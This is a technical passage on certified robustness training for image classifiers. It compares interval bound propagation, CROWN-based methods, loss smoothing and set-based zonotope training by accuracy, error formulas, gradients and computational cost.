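| SABR | (M + 2)T | 5.0 / 1.7 | 2.7 / 14 | 6.7 / 44 | 11 / 18 | 31 / 5.0 |
| MTL-IBP | (M + 2)T | 1.9 / 1.9 | 1.5 / 12 | 10 / 75 | 6.1 / 16 | 42 / 1.4 |
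| TAPS | 2t + K(M + 1)(T − t) | 11 / 1.7 | 2.0 / 13 | 31 / 31 | 9.2 / 11 | 78 / 4.2 |
| STAPS | TAPS + (M + 1)T | 6.9 / 1.9 | 3.9 / 14 | 13 / 83 | 28 / 12 | 92 / 7.2 |

Times are comparable only within a column, because Mao and colleagues used one type of GPU for MNIST and for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and another for the other two settings.

The formulas overstate how much slower SABR is than IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the attack takes ten steps from each of three starting points, so M is 30. The formula gives 32T, 16 times IBP's computation, but training took only 3.7 times as long. If the processor runs the three attacks in parallel, that would explain part of the difference. MTL-IBP needs fewer attack steps. In every setting except CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues used a single step because more steps lowered its verified accuracy.

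Verification often took longer than training. For the MTL-IBP network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, training took 10 hours and certifying the test images took 75. This network depended on the slow verifier, MN-BAB, which certified 64.4 percent of the images, while CROWN-IBP certified 23.3 percent and intervals 0.6 percent. For the network trained with plain IBP, the same three methods certified 56.0, 54.6 and 54.2 percent. The newer losses therefore move much of the computation from training to a single verification afterward.

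The resulting verified accuracies, in percent, show where the additional computation was worthwhile:

| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.3 | 93.8 | 56.0 | 35.3 | 19.8 |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 98.2 | 93.9 | 57.1 | 32.6 | 22.1 |
| SABR | 98.4 | 93.7 | 63.6 | 35.3 | 21.0 |
| MTL-IBP | 98.4 | 93.9 | 64.4 | 35.4 | 27.7 |
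| TAPS | 98.5 | 94.0 | 61.3 | 35.3 | 21.6 |
| STAPS | 98.5 | 93.6 | 64.2 | 35.1 | 22.3 |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP took three times as long to train as IBP and gained more than eight points of certified accuracy. At 8/255 it took twice as long and gained 0.1 points, less than the variation between random seeds, though it raised ordinary accuracy from 48.5 to 54.3 percent. Consistent with this, the best weight for MTL-IBP's interval loss was 0.01 at the smaller radius and 0.5 at the larger one, where a network apparently needs the strong constraint that intervals place on its parameters.

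Weak baselines also accounted for part of the earlier progress. Mao and colleagues raised plain IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from the published 52.9 percent to 56.0 percent by tuning the settings and correcting the use of batch normalization. Most of the newer methods gained less from the same changes.

### Smoothing the loss

Balauca and colleagues smoothed the jumps and bends in the loss while keeping the tight enclosure. Their method, Gaussian loss smoothing, replaces the loss at the current weights with its average over nearby weights drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They proved that this average is continuous and differentiable everywhere, even if the original loss jumps, as long as the loss doesn't grow too fast.

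In the one-neuron network with CROWN, smoothing the lower bound changes its slope to

Φ(w/σ) − φ(w/σ)/σ,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. At w = 0.1 the original slope was 1, which led training away from the jump. With σ = 0.1 the smoothed slope is about −1.6, so a step to raise the bound now leads left, toward the better values. Choosing σ takes some care, since a value that is too small leaves the bad optima in place and one that is too large flattens the loss until it gives no direction.

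Computing an exact average over all nearby weights is infeasible, so Balauca and colleagues tested two estimates. The first, PGPE, computes the loss with a random perturbation added to the weights and again with it subtracted, then compares the two losses. Many such pairs give an estimate of the gradient without a backward pass, so the enclosure need not be differentiable. The second, randomized gradient smoothing (RGS), computes the ordinary gradient at several randomly perturbed copies of the weights and averages the results.

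Only PGPE accounts for the jump in the example. The ordinary gradient is 0 on one side of the jump and 1 on the other, so an average of gradients is never negative and RGS would still move w the wrong way. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS is not guaranteed to follow the smoothed loss where the original loss is discontinuous. Since RGS helped anyway, jumps are probably not the only obstacle.

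Even for an MNIST network with only about 5,000 parameters, training with PGPE took 304 hours of processor time using 256 perturbed copies. Using 1,024 copies took 1,192 hours and raised verified accuracy from 94.2 to 94.5 percent. PGPE did reverse the ranking of IBP and CROWN on this architecture at a radius of 0.1. Ordinary gradients gave 91.2 percent with IBP and 90.0 percent with CROWN, while PGPE gave 87.0 percent with IBP and 91.5 percent with CROWN. At the larger radii, CROWN with PGPE beat IBP with PGPE but not IBP with ordinary gradients.

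RGS worked with two perturbed copies, which only doubles the computation of a training step with CROWN. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a five-layer network with 281,000 parameters reached these verified accuracies:

- 45.4 percent with IBP,
- 53.2 percent with CROWN and ordinary gradients,
- 53.8 percent with MTL-IBP,
- 54.9 percent with CROWN and RGS.

CROWN beat IBP by almost eight points without smoothing, so the paradox did not occur on this network at this radius. Smoothing added less than two points. On a wider version with 1.25 million parameters, CROWN with RGS reached 59.3 percent and MTL-IBP reached 56.4 percent.

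At a radius of 8/255, IBP again did better than CROWN with RGS, reaching 29.1 percent against 25.3. Starting CROWN with RGS from the IBP network's weights raised its result to 29.3 percent, only 0.2 points above IBP. Balauca and colleagues suspect that larger radii make many more neurons unstable, and that only the stronger constraint from intervals keeps such networks certifiable.

Even at the small radius, the tighter enclosure did not produce the best network overall. MTL-IBP, which combines intervals with an attack, reached 64.4 percent on a seven-layer network with 17 million parameters. CROWN required too much computation for a network of that size. So far, a larger network trained with intervals and an attack has performed better than a smaller one trained with a tight enclosure.

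### Intervals in 2025 and 2026

Later work has not changed this ranking. In 2025, Mao and colleagues still considered intervals the most effective enclosure for training, despite the results with smoothing. In February 2026, De Palma called IBP the method of choice for certified training because it is easy to optimize. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, from June 2026, describes IBP as the core of all recent leading methods, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) is about how researchers should compare such methods.

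The reason for preferring intervals depends on the radius. At large radii, training with tight enclosures has produced worse networks, even when researchers had enough computation to use them. At small radii, it can produce better ones, and the main obstacle is the computation required for large networks.

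## Exact error formulas replace sampling in the training loop, 2024

Koller, Ladner and Althoff first posted set-based training in January 2024, and Koller and colleagues published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. The method propagates a zonotope through every layer at every training step, so it needs the approximation error of every neuron for every image. Ladner and Althoff's 2023 verifier found these errors by sampling the activation function. For training, the three researchers derived formulas that use at most four points on the curve to calculate the exact error of a straight-line approximation.

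### One training step

Set-based training keeps the structure of an ordinary training step but replaces vectors with sets:

1. Write the ε-ball around the image x as a zonotope.
2. Propagate this zonotope through the network layer by layer.
3. Compute a loss from the center and the generators of the output zonotope.
4. Propagate the gradients of this loss backward, one for the center and one for each generator.
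5. Update the weights and biases from the sets stored on the way forward and the gradients found on the way back.

The loss in step 3 has one term for accuracy and one for robustness:

(1 − τ) · E(t, c) + (τ/ε) · ‖Y‖_F.

E is an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy, which compares the target t with the center c of the output zonotope Y. The second term contains the F-radius, which measures the size of the zonotope. For n outputs and a generator matrix G, it is

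‖Y‖_F = √( (1/n) · Σᵢⱼ Gᵢⱼ² ).

The F-radius of the ε-ball is ε, so dividing by ε gives the size of the output set relative to the input set. The parameter τ, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms. In earlier experiments, Koller and colleagues set τ to 0.5 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

The two-input network from the earlier sections has the output zonotope 1 + β₁ + β₃/2 + β₄/2. Its F-radius is √(1 + ¼ + ¼) ≈ 1.22, whereas its interval [−1, 3] has a radius of 2.

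Measuring size by the F-radius takes one multiplication per entry of G. The standard formula for volume adds up one determinant for every choice of n generators, which is about 2 × 10²² determinants for ten outputs and 784 generators.

The F-radius can be small even when the bounds are wide. Suppose a single output has 784 generators, each of length 0.05. The F-radius is 0.05 × 28 = 1.4, but the output interval extends 39.2 to each side of the center. The set-based loss is therefore not an upper bound on the worst-case loss, unlike the losses of Wong and Kolter or plain interval bound propagation. A verifier still has to check whether the trained network is robust.

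Set-based training also uses the center in place of the network's output for the unperturbed image, which avoids the extra forward pass that Gowal and colleagues use. The center can differ from that output. In the two-input example, the center is 1, but the network outputs 0 at x = 0.

Koller and colleagues present their loss as an extension of TRADES that uses the F-radius instead of a penalty estimated with an attack. The attack searches in one direction and may miss the largest change. The F-radius covers all directions and comes from a sound enclosure, but it also penalizes values that the network never outputs.

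### A gradient for every output in the set

Differentiating the loss with respect to the center and the generators gives a second pair of a vector and a matrix, which we write as c′ and G′. At the output of the network they are

c′ = (1 − τ) · ∇E(t, c), G′ = τ / (ε · n · ‖Y‖_F) · G.

Koller and colleagues also treat this pair as a zonotope, which they call a gradient set. The output c + Gβ has the gradient c′ + G′β, with the same coefficients β.

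For the two-input network, the gradient of the F-radius alone is 0.82β₁ + 0.41β₃ + 0.41β₄. It is 1.63 at the highest output (3), 0 at the center, and −1.63 at the lowest output (−1). Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it lowers high outputs and raises low ones, shrinking the set toward its center.

At a linear layer, the backward pass multiplies c′ and every column of G′ by the transposed weight matrix. The weights and biases of the layer then have the gradients

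∇W = c′cᵀ + G′Gᵀ, ∇b = c′,

where c and G describe the set that entered the layer, and c′ and G′ the gradients at its output. Ordinary training uses one such product, the gradient vector times the transposed input vector. Set-based training adds a product for every generator.

We can read the formula as an average over the points where every coefficient in β is −1 or 1. For each such point, ordinary training would use the product (c′ + G′β)(c + Gβ)ᵀ. When we average these products over all choices of signs, the mixed terms cancel and c′cᵀ + G′Gᵀ remains. With q generators, one matrix product therefore replaces an average over 2^q points.

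The last layer of the two-input network computes a₁ + a₂, and its input zonotope has these two rows of generators:

a₁: (½, ½, ½, 0), a₂: (½, −½, 0, ½).

Multiplying them by (0.82, 0, 0.41, 0.41) gives a gradient of 0.61 for both weights. A training step on the F-radius therefore reduces both weights, which narrows the output.

The paper contrasts the gradient set with the single gradient that DiffAI and interval bound propagation compute from a worst-case output. This contrast is partly a matter of wording, because the upper bound c + Σ|Gⱼ| also has a derivative with respect to every generator, and automatic differentiation propagates all of them back through the network. In the example, those derivatives are (1, 0, 1, 1), so every generator that affects the output gets the same derivative whatever its length, while the F-radius gives the longest generator the largest derivative. The methods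 differ more in their choice of loss than in the number of gradients.

### Where a line and a curve are furthest apart

To enclose an activation function f on the interval [l, u], Koller and colleagues use the slope of the chord,

m = (f(u) − f(l)) / (u − l),

and the line mx through the origin. The difference f(x) − mx takes its largest and smallest values either at an end of the interval or at a point where its derivative is zero. For tanh, that second condition is

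1 − tanh² x − m = 0, so x = ± artanh √(1 − m).

Here artanh is the inverse of tanh. The equation has a simple solution because a line has a constant derivative, so x appears only inside the tanh. The parabolas of Kochdumper and colleagues don't allow this, because their derivatives depend on x.

The program evaluates the difference at l, u and the two solutions, discards any solution outside [l, u], and takes the minimum and maximum of the remaining values. On [−1, 2], m is about 0.575 and the solutions are ±0.778. Both are in the interval, and the error ranges from −0.204 to 0.204. These are the true extremes, so the bounds need no safety margin.

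Discarding solutions outside the input interval tightens the error interval on [−0.5, 2]. The slope is 0.570 and the solutions are ±0.785, but only the positive one lies in the input interval. The difference is 0.208 there and −0.177 at both ends, so the error interval is [−0.177, 0.208]. Keeping the negative solution would have widened it to ±0.208. The image enclosure shifts the center by the midpoint of the error interval, 0.015, and adds a generator of half the error interval's width, 0.192.

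At least one solution always lies inside the interval, because the slope of the chord is the average slope of the curve between l and u, and a smooth curve must have that slope at some point between them.

The logistic sigmoid is a stretched and shifted tanh:

σ(x) = ½ ( tanh(x/2) + 1 ).

Its slope is ¼(1 − tanh²(x/2)), and setting this equal to m gives

x = ± 2 artanh √(1 − 4m).

On [−2, 4], for example, m is about 0.144, the solutions are ±1.557, and the difference between the sigmoid and the line ranges from 0.398 to 0.602. Half the width of this range is 0.102, exactly half the error of tanh on [−1, 2]. The middle of the range is 0.5 because the line runs through the origin and the sigmoid is 0.5 at zero. The image enclosure adds this 0.5 to the center.

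The height of the line therefore does not affect the enclosure. In *End-To-End Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, an earlier version of the paper, Koller, Ladner and Althoff placed the line to meet the curve at the midpoint of the interval. For tanh on [−1, 2], this raises the line by 0.175 and lowers both ends of the error interval by the same amount, so the enclosure does not change. The later version drops the offset.

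The formulas also hold for any other slope between 0 and the steepest slope of the curve, not just the slope of the chord. As a check, Singh and colleagues' enclosure on [−1, 2] has a slope of 0.071. Inserting this slope gives the solutions ±2, so the extremes are at the two ends of the interval, as Singh and colleagues had arranged, and the error equals the half-width of their enclosure, 0.757.

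### Why the chord never has the larger error

Koller and colleagues prove that the chord's enclosure of an s-shaped function never has a larger area than Singh's. They compare the widths of the two error intervals, because the length u − l is the same for both.

Let m be the chord's slope and λ be Singh's slope. Since λ is the smallest slope of the curve on the interval and m is the average slope, λ ≤ m. Let p and q be points where f(x) − mx reaches its minimum and maximum on the interval. We can choose them so that p ≤ q. For tanh and the sigmoid, a minimum inside the interval lies to the left of a maximum inside it. If an extreme occurs at one end, it also occurs at the other, because f(x) − mx has the same value at both ends, so we can choose the end that makes p ≤ q.

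The width of the chord's error interval is

f(q) − f(p) − m(q − p).

Replacing m with the smaller λ can only increase this expression, to f(q) − f(p) − λ(q − p), which is the rise of f(x) − λx from p to q. Because f(x) − λx never decreases and p and q lie between l and u, this rise is at most the rise from l to u, which is the width of Singh's error interval.

Singh's enclosure gives the exact range of a single neuron, so an enclosure with a smaller area does not always give tighter bounds. The chord has an advantage when a later layer combines neurons. Suppose two neurons both compute tanh(x), with x in [−1, 2], and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is 0. With chords, the shared parts cancel and leave two errors of up to 0.204 each, so the bounds are ±0.408. With Singh's enclosure the bounds are ±1.514, only slightly tighter than the ±1.726 from interval arithmetic.

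Koller and colleagues give one example in which the choice of enclosure determines whether verification succeeds. For a small network after ordinary training, and one Fashion-MNIST image at a radius of 0.005, the output set computed with chords avoids the incorrect classes, but the set computed with Singh's enclosure overlaps them. A single image does not show how often this happens. Their later training experiments with Singh's enclosure use ReLU networks, so they do not test the s-shaped functions that the proof covers.

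### Gradients through the slope and the error

The slope and the error depend on l and u, which depend on the center and generators of the incoming set, which in turn depend on all the weights of the earlier layers. The backward pass must account for this. If a neuron's input has center c and generator entries Gⱼ, and l and u come from the interval hull, the slope changes by

∂m/∂c = ( f′(u) − f′(l) ) / (u − l),

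∂m/∂Gⱼ = sign(Gⱼ) · ( f′(u) + f′(l) − 2m ) / (u − l).

The error at a candidate point x* is f(x*) − mx*. Its derivative with respect to any entry g of the incoming set is

( f′(x*) − m ) · ∂x*/∂g − x* · ∂m/∂g.

If x* lies inside the interval, f′(x*) equals m and the first term disappears, so the program never has to differentiate the inverse tanh. If x* is an endpoint of the interval, it moves with l or u, and the first term stays.

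For tanh on [−1, 2], the derivative of the slope with respect to the interval's radius is −0.220. Multiplying by −0.778 gives a derivative of 0.171 for the upper error. Widening the interval by 0.1 at both ends should therefore raise the error by about 0.017, and recomputing it on [−1.1, 2.1] shows a rise from 0.204 to 0.221.

The gradient set then passes back through an activation function by three routes. Let c′ and G′ be the gradients at the neuron's output, d₀ the middle of the error interval and d half its width. The backward pass

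- multiplies c′ and the entries of G′ for the existing generators by the slope m,
- adds (c′c + Σⱼ G′ⱼGⱼ) times the gradient of m, because a change in the input also changes the slope,
- adds c′ times the gradient of d₀, and the entry of G′ for the neuron's new generator times the gradient of d.

The last two routes affect the gradient too much to ignore. For a single tanh neuron with input 0.5 + 1.5β₁, again over the interval [−1, 2], the output zonotope is 0.288 + 0.863β₁ + 0.204β₂, with an F-radius of 0.887. Treating m and d as constants would give a derivative of this F-radius with respect to the input generator of 0.56, twice the full derivative of 0.28. The full derivative is smaller because the curve flattens at both ends, so a wider interval has a smaller slope. The error from ignoring this could compound from layer to layer.

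These enclosures also avoid the jumps that Jovanović and colleagues found in other training losses. A solution enters the interval at an endpoint, where its error equals the error already computed for that endpoint. The maximum can switch from one candidate point to another, but this creates a kink in the loss, not a jump. The slopes still depend on the bounds through quotients, so the sensitivity that Jovanović and colleagues blamed for the poor results of zonotopes remains.

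### Counting evaluations in a training run

To see how much sampling would add, take the largest network from the earlier round of experiments on MNIST. It has seven hidden layers of 250 neurons, 1,750 in all, and training ran for 100 epochs over 60,000 images. With one enclosure per neuron, image and epoch, the number of single-neuron enclosures is

1,750 × 60,000 × 100 = 10.5 billion.

Suppose every neuron used tanh and had inputs in [−1, 2]. The sample counts worked out for this interval, with a margin of 0.001, then lead to these totals:

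| Way of finding the error | Points per neuron | Evaluations in the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-point formula | 4 | 42 billion |
| Samples, bound on the second derivative | 31 | 326 billion |
| Samples, slope on this interval | 758 | 8.0 trillion |
| Samples, rule of Kochdumper and colleagues | 1,727 | 18.1 trillion |

The formula reduces computation by a factor of about 430 compared with the published sampling rule, but only by a factor of about 8 compared with the sampling rule that needs the least computation. Counting four tanh evaluations for the formula overstates its work, because tanh equals ±√(1 − m) at the two solutions. The program only has to evaluate tanh at l and u, then compute a square root and an inverse tanh.

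The formula's advantage is larger on wide intervals. On [−10, 20], the published rule needs about 28,000 samples, while the formula still needs four points. Training can produce such intervals early, before the network has learned to keep its sets small.

This is an illustration, because Koller and colleagues trained ReLU networks, which need no sampling. The robustness reported for those networks therefore does not test the tanh and sigmoid formulas. Exact errors for curved functions were also not entirely new to training, since *PaRoT* already had them for the sigmoid.

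### How impractical is sampling?

The two versions of the paper give different reasons for avoiding the older approach. In the earlier one, Koller and colleagues call sampling-based enclosures impractical because training requires so many forward passes. In the 2025 version, they instead cite the polynomial regression, which they consider too slow for backpropagation. They support neither reason with measurements, and the 2025 version does not time sampling against the formulas.

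Both reasons concern the 2023 verifier's algorithm, which processes a layer's neurons one at a time. Backpropagation would have to differentiate each neuron's polynomial fit and its error.

The formulas apply the same few operations to every neuron, whatever its interval, so a graphics processor can handle a whole layer for a whole batch at once instead of looping over neurons. With 128 images and 250 neurons per layer, each layer has 32,000 intervals and 128,000 candidate points. Koller and colleagues stress that their training step consists of matrix products, sums, and minimum and maximum operations, which graphics processors perform quickly.

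Sampling fits this pattern less well, because the number of samples needed for a given margin depends on the width of the interval. A program could still use the same number of samples for every neuron and let the margin vary. At 1,727 samples per neuron, the same layer would produce 55 million values. These would take up about 220 megabytes in single precision, a small fraction of the 40 gigabytes of memory on the processor used in the experiments. Fitting a straight line can also be fast, because with evenly spaced samples the least-squares slope is a weighted sum of the function values divided by the width of the interval, and its derivative is easy to compute. Some of the speedup over the old algorithm may therefore come from processing neurons together, which sampling would also allow.

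Sampling would add less than a tenth to the arithmetic of the forward pass, if we assume that one evaluation of tanh takes as long as 20 multiplications. Sampling every neuron by the published rule takes about 3 million evaluations per image. Carrying one vector through the 1,750-neuron network takes 573,500 multiplications, one per weight, so sampling requires as much arithmetic as carrying 105 more vectors. A zonotope for the full ε-ball already has 785 vectors in the first layer and can have more than 2,500 in the last. Sampling's share of the running time could be higher, since graphics processors are particularly efficient at large matrix products.

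For a full zonotope, the formulas are therefore useful more because they are exact and have simple gradients than because they save evaluations. The savings matter more when training carries fewer generators. With a fixed set of 50, the whole zonotope would consist of 51 vectors, and sampling by the published rule would take about twice as much arithmetic as propagating it.

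## How cost grows with input dimension and number of generators, 2024

Most of the arithmetic in set-based training is multiplying generator matrices by weight matrices, and this work grows quickly with image size. Finding each neuron's approximation error takes only a small part of the arithmetic. In the April 2024 version of their paper, Koller and colleagues reported 20.0 seconds per epoch on MNIST and 421.1 seconds on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input coordinates, about four times as many as an MNIST image, but an epoch took 21 times as long.

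### One layer at a time

Take a zonotope with n dimensions and q generators that arrives at an activation layer. We write O(nq) for an amount of work that is at most a fixed multiple of nq. The image enclosure consists of four calculations:

1. The interval hull adds up the absolute values of q entries for each neuron, then subtracts the sum from the center and adds it to the center. This takes O(nq).
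2. The error search computes a slope for each neuron and compares the curve with the line at no more than four points, which takes O(n).
3. The scaling multiplies each neuron's center and its q generator entries by the slope, which takes O(nq).
4. Adding the error shifts each neuron's center and creates one generator per neuron with a single nonzero entry, which takes O(n).

An activation layer therefore takes O(nq) time. A linear layer from n neurons to m neurons has mn weights and multiplies each by one entry of every generator, so it takes O(mnq) time.

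In practice, enclosing a layer's activations takes far less computation than passing the result through the next linear layer. For an MNIST image with 784 generators at the first activation layer of a network with 250 neurons per layer, the hull takes about 196,000 additions, the scaling about as many multiplications, and the error search at most 1,000 comparisons. The next linear layer multiplies 1,034 generators and the center by a 250 × 250 matrix, which takes 65 million multiplications, 330 times as many as the scaling.

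Koller and colleagues give a higher figure for the activation layer, O(n²q). They write the scaling as a product with a diagonal matrix of slopes and count it as a full matrix product. This is a valid upper bound, but a program can skip the zeros off the diagonal. In a network with seven hidden layers of 250 neurons, full products would take 672 million multiplications per MNIST image, whereas scaling entry by entry takes 2.7 million. Skipping the zeros doesn't change the order for the whole network, because a linear layer between two layers of n neurons also takes O(n²q).

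### Two sources of generators

The ε-ball contributes n₀ generators, one per input coordinate, and each activation layer adds up to one per neuron. The total is therefore at most n₀ plus the sum of the hidden layers' widths. In the network with seven hidden layers of 250 neurons, an MNIST image starts with 784 generators and ends with up to 2,534.

Only unstable ReLUs need a new generator, but generators for the stable ones are harder to leave out in a batch. Different images have different unstable neurons, so a program that stores the whole batch in one rectangular array needs a column for every neuron that is unstable for at least one image. The counts below assume one generator per neuron.

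Now let n_max be the number of neurons in the widest layer, including the input, and q the final number of generators. No linear layer takes more than O(n_max² q), so a forward pass through k layers takes

O(n_max² · q · k).

The backward pass needs two more products at each linear layer, one for the gradient set and one for the weight gradient G′Gᵀ. Both take O(mnq), so a training step takes about three times as much arithmetic as the forward pass but is still O(mnq). Ordinary training also needs three products per layer, but each involves only one vector. Koller and colleagues therefore describe q as the only additional factor compared with ordinary training.

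Their 2025 version defines n_max as the width of the widest layer after the input. If the input is wider than every hidden layer, this leaves out the dimension that affects the cost most. Including the input makes the bound valid but very loose, because with n_max = n₀ and q at least n₀, it grows with the cube of the input dimension. The April 2024 version has a sharper bound, which replaces n_max² with the largest product of two neighboring layers' widths. For a CIFAR-10 image and hidden layers of 250 neurons, that product is 3,072 × 250. The input dimension enters the bound once through this product and once through q, so the bound grows quadratically with it. Koller and colleagues also describe the growth as quadratic.

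### When the growth is quadratic

An exact count shows when the quadratic term takes over. Let r be the number of weights in the network, which is also the number of multiplications in an ordinary forward pass. The center and the n₀ generators of the ε-ball pass through the whole network, so each takes r multiplications. A generator that an activation layer creates passes only through the layers after it. If activation layer i has nᵢ neurons and rᵢ weights come after it, the total is

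(1 + n₀) · r + Σᵢ nᵢrᵢ.

For seven hidden layers of 250 neurons and ten outputs, r is 573,500 with the 784 inputs of MNIST and 1,145,500 with the 3,072 inputs of CIFAR-10. The forward pass for one image then takes these numbers of multiplications, in millions:

| Vectors | 784 inputs | 3,072 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Center | 0.57 | 1.15 |
| Generators from the ε-ball | 449.6 | 3,519.0 |
| Generators from activation layers | 332.5 | 332.5 |
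| Total | 782.7 | 3,852.6 |

The input dimension enters the largest term twice, as the number of generators and through the size of the first weight matrix, which is part of r. The term is close to quadratic in the input dimension only if the first matrix holds most of the weights. On MNIST it holds a third of them, and doubling the number of inputs would roughly double the total arithmetic. On CIFAR-10 it holds two thirds, and doubling the inputs would triple the total. Doubling the inputs comes close to quadrupling the arithmetic only for much larger images.

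The generators from activation layers require 332.5 million multiplications regardless of input dimension. A network with the same hidden layers but only four inputs would still need 334 million multiplications, more than 40 percent of the total for MNIST. The number of multiplications for activation generators grows with depth because each layer has to process the generators from all earlier layers. In a deep network with equally wide layers, doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples this number. Reducing the number of input generators therefore saves the most computation for large images and little for a deep network with few inputs.

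Much of the quadratic term is also avoidable. The first generator matrix is εI, so its product with a weight matrix W is εW, which only requires scaling the weights by ε. The pseudocode of Koller and colleagues multiplies the two matrices in full even in the first layer, and the table counts the full product. The shortcut would reduce the total from 783 million to 629 million on MNIST and from 3,853 million to 1,494 million on CIFAR-10. εW is also the same for every image, so it could be computed once per batch and shared until the first activation layer, where each image gets its own slopes. The weight gradient of the first layer simplifies in the same way, since G′Gᵀ becomes εG′.

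With the hidden layers fixed, the shortcut makes the arithmetic grow only linearly with the input dimension. Lyu and colleagues use it to start their forward linear bounds, taking the first weight matrix itself as the first layer's coefficients.

### Memory

The generator matrix of a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 × 3,072 entries before it enters the network. In single precision, at four bytes per number, it takes about 38 megabytes per image and 4.8 gigabytes for a batch of 128. The matrix for an MNIST image takes 2.5 megabytes.

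Training must also keep the sets from the forward pass, because the backward pass needs them. If it stores the generators before and after every activation layer, the network with seven hidden layers of 250 neurons needs about 12 gigabytes per batch for CIFAR-10, including the input sets, and 3.3 gigabytes for MNIST. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 would store about 3.4 megabytes of neuron values for the same batch. The sets fit into the processor's 40 gigabytes of memory, although the gradient sets and temporary copies need more space.

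Larger images use up this memory quickly. Tiny ImageNet's 64 × 64 color images have 12,288 coordinates each. A full generator matrix takes 604 megabytes per image, so a batch of 64 would take 38.7 gigabytes before the first layer is computed. For a 224 × 224 color image, a single matrix would take 91 gigabytes. The two bounds that IBP stores for the same image take 1.2 megabytes.

A program can again avoid storing εI, because it contains only one distinct number. This doesn't solve the problem for convolutional networks, where the hidden layers can be much larger than the image. The network from the 2025 experiments begins with 32 filters of 3 × 3 pixels, which produce more than 21,000 neurons for an MNIST image. After one activation layer, a full zonotope would have over 22,000 generators, and its matrix would take almost 2 gigabytes per image. A convolution has few weights per neuron, so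 each vector takes less arithmetic than it would in a dense layer, but the generator matrix is just as large. Koller and colleagues trained this network with a reduced number of generators.

### Arithmetic and measured time

The April 2024 version reports these times per epoch, in seconds, on an A100 graphics processor:

| Dataset | Ordinary | IBP | Set-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.8 | 8.0 | 20.0 |
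| CIFAR-10 | 3.2 | 11.2 | 421.1 |

At these rates, 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 would take about 5 minutes with ordinary training and almost 12 hours with set-based training.

It is unclear which network the MNIST times belong to. The table's caption and its column heading disagree, and one indicates five layers of 100 neurons while the other indicates seven of 250. The smaller network takes about 0.10 billion multiplications for the forward pass of a zonotope, and the larger one 0.78 billion. This is how the increase in arithmetic over an ordinary forward pass compares with the increase in epoch time:

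| Dataset and network | Increase in multiplications | Increase in epoch time |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, five layers of 100 | 873 times | 7 times |
| MNIST, seven layers of 250 | 1,365 times | 7 times |
| CIFAR-10, seven layers of 250 | 3,363 times | 132 times |

Time grew far less than arithmetic in every case. We can infer part of the reason from the ordinary runs. With batches of 128, an MNIST epoch has 469 steps, so an ordinary step took about 6 milliseconds. Even on the larger network, the forward and backward passes for one batch need only about 195 million multiplications. The A100 is rated at 19.5 trillion single-precision operations per second, counting a multiplication and an addition as two, and at that speed it could do this in 0.02 milliseconds. Almost all of the 6 milliseconds must have gone into other work, such as starting each operation on the processor and moving data.

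An ordinary step therefore leaves the processor mostly idle, and a zonotope can use the idle capacity. Multiplying a weight matrix by a thousand vectors at once still requires starting only one operation, and it keeps many more of the processor's arithmetic units busy. A slowdown measured against ordinary training on a small network does little to predict the slowdown on larger ones, because once the generators fill the processor, more arithmetic takes more time.

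The set-based runs on CIFAR-10 seem to have passed that point. A step needs about 1.2 trillion multiplications, including the backward pass, which would take 0.12 seconds at the rated speed. It took 1.08 seconds. The remaining time may have gone into reading and writing several gigabytes of generators, entry-by-entry calculations in the activation layers, or temporary copies, but the published times don't separate these.

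The same estimate gives some evidence about which MNIST network was used. A set-based MNIST step took 43 milliseconds, which implies about a thirteenth of the rated speed if the network had five layers of 100 neurons, and two thirds if it had seven layers of 250. The CIFAR-10 run reached about a ninth, so the smaller network seems more likely. This evidence would be weaker if the software used the A100's special units for matrix products, which are several times faster.

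The choice of network also affects what the times imply about scaling. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and MNIST has 60,000. If both datasets used the larger network, an epoch on CIFAR-10 took 4 times as much forward arithmetic as one on MNIST but 21 times as long, which the quadratic term can't explain. If MNIST used the smaller network, CIFAR-10 took 31 times as much arithmetic, and part of the slowdown came from the larger hidden layers rather than the larger images. The two times don't cleanly show how the method scales with input dimension in either case. A clean test would keep the hidden layers fixed and train on the same images at several resolutions.

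### Compared with intervals and backward passes

IBP takes 2r multiplications per image. Going from MNIST to CIFAR-10 doubles the arithmetic for both IBP and an ordinary pass, but increases it almost fivefold for full zonotopes. The measured times reflect this difference. A set-based epoch took 2.5 times as long as an IBP epoch on MNIST and 38 times as long on CIFAR-10.

Methods that use linear relaxation can avoid the factor n₀ by working backward from the outputs. CROWN-IBP takes O(K · r) for K outputs, or O(r) with loss fusion. According to Xu and colleagues, propagating linear functions of the input forward takes O(n₀ · r), the same order as the ε-ball's share of the zonotope computation.

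A classifier for small images has hundreds or thousands of inputs and often only ten outputs, so the backward direction needs far fewer vectors. For the network with seven hidden layers of 250 neurons, we calculated the multiplications that each method needs to bound the outputs for one image, in millions:

| Method | 784 inputs | 3,072 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 1.7 | 3.4 |
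| CROWN-IBP, ten outputs | 6.9 | 13.7 |
| Zonotope, with the shortcut in the first layer | 629 | 1,494 |
| Zonotope, full products | 783 | 3,853 |
| CROWN | 1,062 | 2,784 |

CROWN-IBP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, needs less than a hundredth of the arithmetic of a full zonotope, even without loss fusion. Full CROWN, which makes two backward passes for every hidden neuron, needs about as much as the zonotope. Koller and colleagues note that some linear relaxation methods are similar in complexity to their own. With fixed hidden layers, CROWN's arithmetic grows linearly with the input dimension, which is why the full zonotope needs more arithmetic than CROWN on CIFAR-10.

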